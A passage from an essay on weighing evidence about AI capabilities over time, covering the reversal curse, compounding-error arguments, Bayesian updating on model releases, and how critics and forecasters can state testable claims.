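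The models also handled facts from the training text well when a question named people in the same order as the text, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the question reversed the order. Training on both orders reduced the problem, and diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right, didn't show it. This is very strong evidence for a mechanism, because the researchers ruled out the rival explanation and changing the suspected cause reduced or eliminated the failure.

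Testers have to choose the reversed question carefully. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping two names doesn't always give a valid inference. If A is B's father, B is not A's father, so a model that rejects the swapped statement is correct.

But a failure may not last, even if researchers have correctly identified its cause. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, note that much earlier research treated the curse as a fundamental limit of autoregressive models. They kept the left-to-right design and changed only the fine-tuning data, and a model with a billion parameters went from succeeding on almost none of the reversal tasks to succeeding on half. Half is still a poor score, so the weakness is real, but "fundamental limit" was too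 strong. The curse concerns facts a model has to recall from training. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, models handled reversal when the fact was in the prompt, so a product that looks things up before answering may hardly be affected.

### Compounding errors

A more famous mechanism has done worse. Yann LeCun argued that long answers from autoregressive models are bound to go wrong. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

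$$(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. LeCun accepted that training could lower the error rate, but in slides for a New York University seminar he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

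The formula follows if errors are independent and a model never recovers from one. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford site, accepts the algebra and says the real question is whether trained systems meet those conditions, especially when something checks their work. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites evidence that they don't. Error rates sometimes fall partway through an answer. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one also improves accuracy on reasoning tasks, which would be hard to explain if every long answer drifted into error.

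Even if the assumptions were right, the formula wouldn't set a fixed limit. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it around. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of $s$ is

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 99% accurate per step can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time, while one that is 99.9% accurate can complete a task of about 693 steps equally often. The improvement per step looks tiny on a short benchmark, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

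Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and then named words one after another while the model kept a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. When models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best open model tested was getting fewer than half of its totals right within 15 turns.

This was partly because the models' accuracy per step fell as the task went on, which is worse than LeCun assumed in his formula. When the researchers put wrong totals in the record, the models made more mistakes afterwards, and making the models bigger didn't fix this.

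Letting models reason before answering kept earlier errors from throwing them off and let them carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

Reasoning models still produce one token after another, which is the feature LeCun blamed, so it seems a stretch to defend him by calling reasoning a major redesign. He identified a real weakness in models that answer directly, but wrongly assumed that only abandoning the design would help.

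Newer versions of the argument face a similar problem. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) offers a theorem that a sufficiently long single chain of reasoning must break down. The theorem depends on an idealised assumption, which the paper doesn't derive, that uncertainty keeps accumulating. The paper also finds that dividing the task into segments and resetting between them suppresses the effect. If so, the limit applies to a model reasoning in one unbroken run, and a harness that splits up the work can avoid it. Compounding errors may remain a serious obstacle where nobody can tell at the end of a segment whether it went well.

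### Progress that people already expect

A half-life already assumes that AI will improve, so anyone who uses one shouldn't count that improvement again when it happens.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states the general rule. Before seeing any evidence, the average of the probabilities a person might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the probability they hold now:

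$$P(H) = P(H\mid E)\,P(E) + P(H\mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

If one result would make a claim more probable, the opposite result has to make it less probable. Yudkowsky's example of breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who described witch trials in 1631. A wicked life was taken as proof of the accused's guilt, and so was a good life, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. Some AI critics make a similar mistake when they treat every failure as proof that a model can't reason and every success as memorisation. Some enthusiasts do the reverse, counting every success as proof of ability and blaming every failure on bad prompting.

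The rule doesn't say that people can't predict which way they will change their minds. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote about AI risk while working for Open Philanthropy, gives an example about the danger of AI that works equally well for its capabilities. In 2023 he imagined someone 80% sure that GPT-6 would be "scary smart". That person would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't. Their probability of catastrophe should already be

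$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 42\%$$

People who expect GPT-6 to perform well will probably become more worried when it appears, but only by 8 points. If it disappoints, they should become less worried by 32 points, because an unexpected failure is stronger evidence than an expected success.

Carlsmith points out that nobody should think there is more than a $1/x$ chance that their probability will later be $x$ times as high. A critic who gives AI a 1% chance of doing some task by 2030 should be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 10%. If the critic can easily imagine a release next spring raising their estimate to 10%, 1% is already too low. Carlsmith applied this kind of check to himself. He had once put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, while giving a 65% chance that the advanced systems creating the risk would exist by then. That implied only about an 8%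 risk if such systems existed, and he realised he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant.

How much a result surprises people also depends on what they had forecast. Many people were astonished when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A commenter under *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that the result was right on trend for anyone who thought time horizons were doubling every three and a half months. The people who were astonished should have revised their forecasts substantially, while the commenter had almost no reason to.

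Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay notes that several updates in the same direction are normal when people are learning about something that drifts slowly, such as interest rates. Someone who doesn't know how fast AI is improving may reasonably raise their estimate two or three times in a row. But a long run of such updates was unlikely given what they first believed, so it suggests that the rate of improvement they started with was wrong.

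### How much one release should count

A single release is noisy evidence about the pace of AI progress. A company may be aiming for a cheaper model rather than a stronger one, or may release a model early to answer a competitor. Suppose a new model beats expectations 60% of the time if progress is speeding up and 40% of the time if it isn't. Seeing one model beat expectations then raises a 50% belief in faster progress to 60%, and seeing a second, independent one do so raises it to 69%.

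Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) shows how this works over a longer period. At the start of 2025, the author gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. That August he lowered it to about 15%. METR's time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than before, but he had thought much faster progress quite plausible. When that didn't happen, conservation of expected evidence required him to lower his forecast, even though progress had sped up.

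A reader asked whether this was too much to conclude from one model. The author replied in the comments at Redwood Research that most of the change came from the year as a whole, and that GPT-5 only prompted the write-up.

In April 2026 he raised the same forecast to a little under 30%. He wrote that the first pair of models to beat his expectations, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, "isn't that much of an update by itself", because some releases are bound to be big jumps. Then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again, and he saw systems complete software projects that would take people months. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from the same company, so they are not fully independent evidence, and the completed projects probably justify more of the increase.

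He first roughly halved the odds in his forecast, then slightly more than doubled them. Constant swings would suggest a mistake, but one reversal like that doesn't. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated that a consistent forecaster should have less than a 0.5% chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times in a row. Anyone whose opinion rises with every launch and falls with every disappointing week is overreacting to both.

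### How successes age

Evidence of a success lasts longer than evidence of a failure in one respect. Once a system has done X, it remains true that an AI system can do X. But a customer wants to know whether the version on sale will do X in everyday use.

The same arithmetic applies if we start again with a 50% probability that the system is capable, and a capable system passes the test 90% of the time. If an incapable system would pass 10% of the time, through leaked answers or a lax grader, a pass raises the probability to 90%. If an incapable system would pass 30% of the time, a pass raises it only to 75%. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that the ability survives in the version on sale and a 70% chance that it carries over from the test to the customer's own work. Even after a pass on the better test, with the 10% rate, the customer has only a $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.7$, or about 57%,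 chance of getting the ability. These figures are illustrative too, but they show how a genuine success can leave a buyer with little better than even odds.

OpenAI's o3 illustrates the loss between versions, because the model released to the public was different from the one previewed. Wildeford writes in *GPT-5* that the results shown in December 2024 far exceeded expectations, but that the release was slower and underwhelming by comparison.

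The software projects in the 2026 Redwood Research post show how much better AI agents do on favourable tasks than on ordinary work. On two of the projects, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work for a person. The author had spent an hour or two writing guidance, had to remind the agents to keep going, and judged the code quality low. He also estimated that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and therefore much shorter than on projects like these. The claim that AI can do months of programming was true of these projects, but a manager with a vague specification and no automatic tests shouldn't expect the same result.

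### What critics and forecasters should write down

Whoever makes a claim is best placed to prevent most of these confusions. Critics who report a failure and forecasters who predict a success should both state the system's configuration, the date, what would change their minds, and when they will check again.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) handles the first two well. It limits its findings to the four model families it tested (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and reports their versions and reasoning settings. It warns that reruns may differ because providers change their systems, and recommends that later users recheck the answers to its questions. Because Gemini helped write some of the questions, the paper relies on failures that all four families shared rather than on how the families ranked.

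*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) lists what each of its results does not show. A Qwen model made 33 unsupported claims in 512 first responses, about 6%. The paper says this is the frequency in one exact setup, not a rate for real use or for Qwen models in general, which should keep most readers from taking the number out of context.

The evidence for a forecast can become outdated before the forecast's date arrives. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* sets a date for checking its prediction, but part of its case is that progress from GPT-4 to o3-mini was only moderate, and newer models have long since replaced both. The prediction may still come true, but defending it now requires newer evidence.

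Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is more explicit about what would count as evidence. It expects Anthropic's prediction to be clearly falsified by mid-2027 and describes the weaker systems it expects instead. It also warns that if companies keep their most powerful systems private, outsiders may have to wait longer to learn whether the prediction was right.

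The half-life can help set the date of the next test. In the earlier example, the good test left a 9% chance that the best system could do X. A critic who wants to retest before that chance reaches 25% has about three months if the half-life is one year, or 13 months if it is four years. A major release or a success on a similar task is a reason to test sooner.

A critic who waits a year to revisit a claim may also find that nobody can rerun the original test for comparison, because the models are no longer available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models it named could no longer be queried by 17 August 2026. It is therefore worth saving the full transcripts. The study also reassessed seven of its own claims and assumptions, without collecting new data, and found that only one still had strong support.

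Here is an invented example of a complete statement from a critic: "On 1 October 2026, I tested three leading systems at maximum reasoning effort, with web access and a budget of $50 per attempt. The best one produced a usable wedding plan in 1 of 20 attempts. I will stop saying that AI can't do this if any public system succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts within the same limits. I will test again in January."

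A forecaster could answer, "I give a 30% chance that a public system will pass that test by the end of 2027. I am 80% sure that the next flagship will improve at the usual rate. If it does, I will raise my forecast to 33%, and if it doesn't, I will lower it to 18%."
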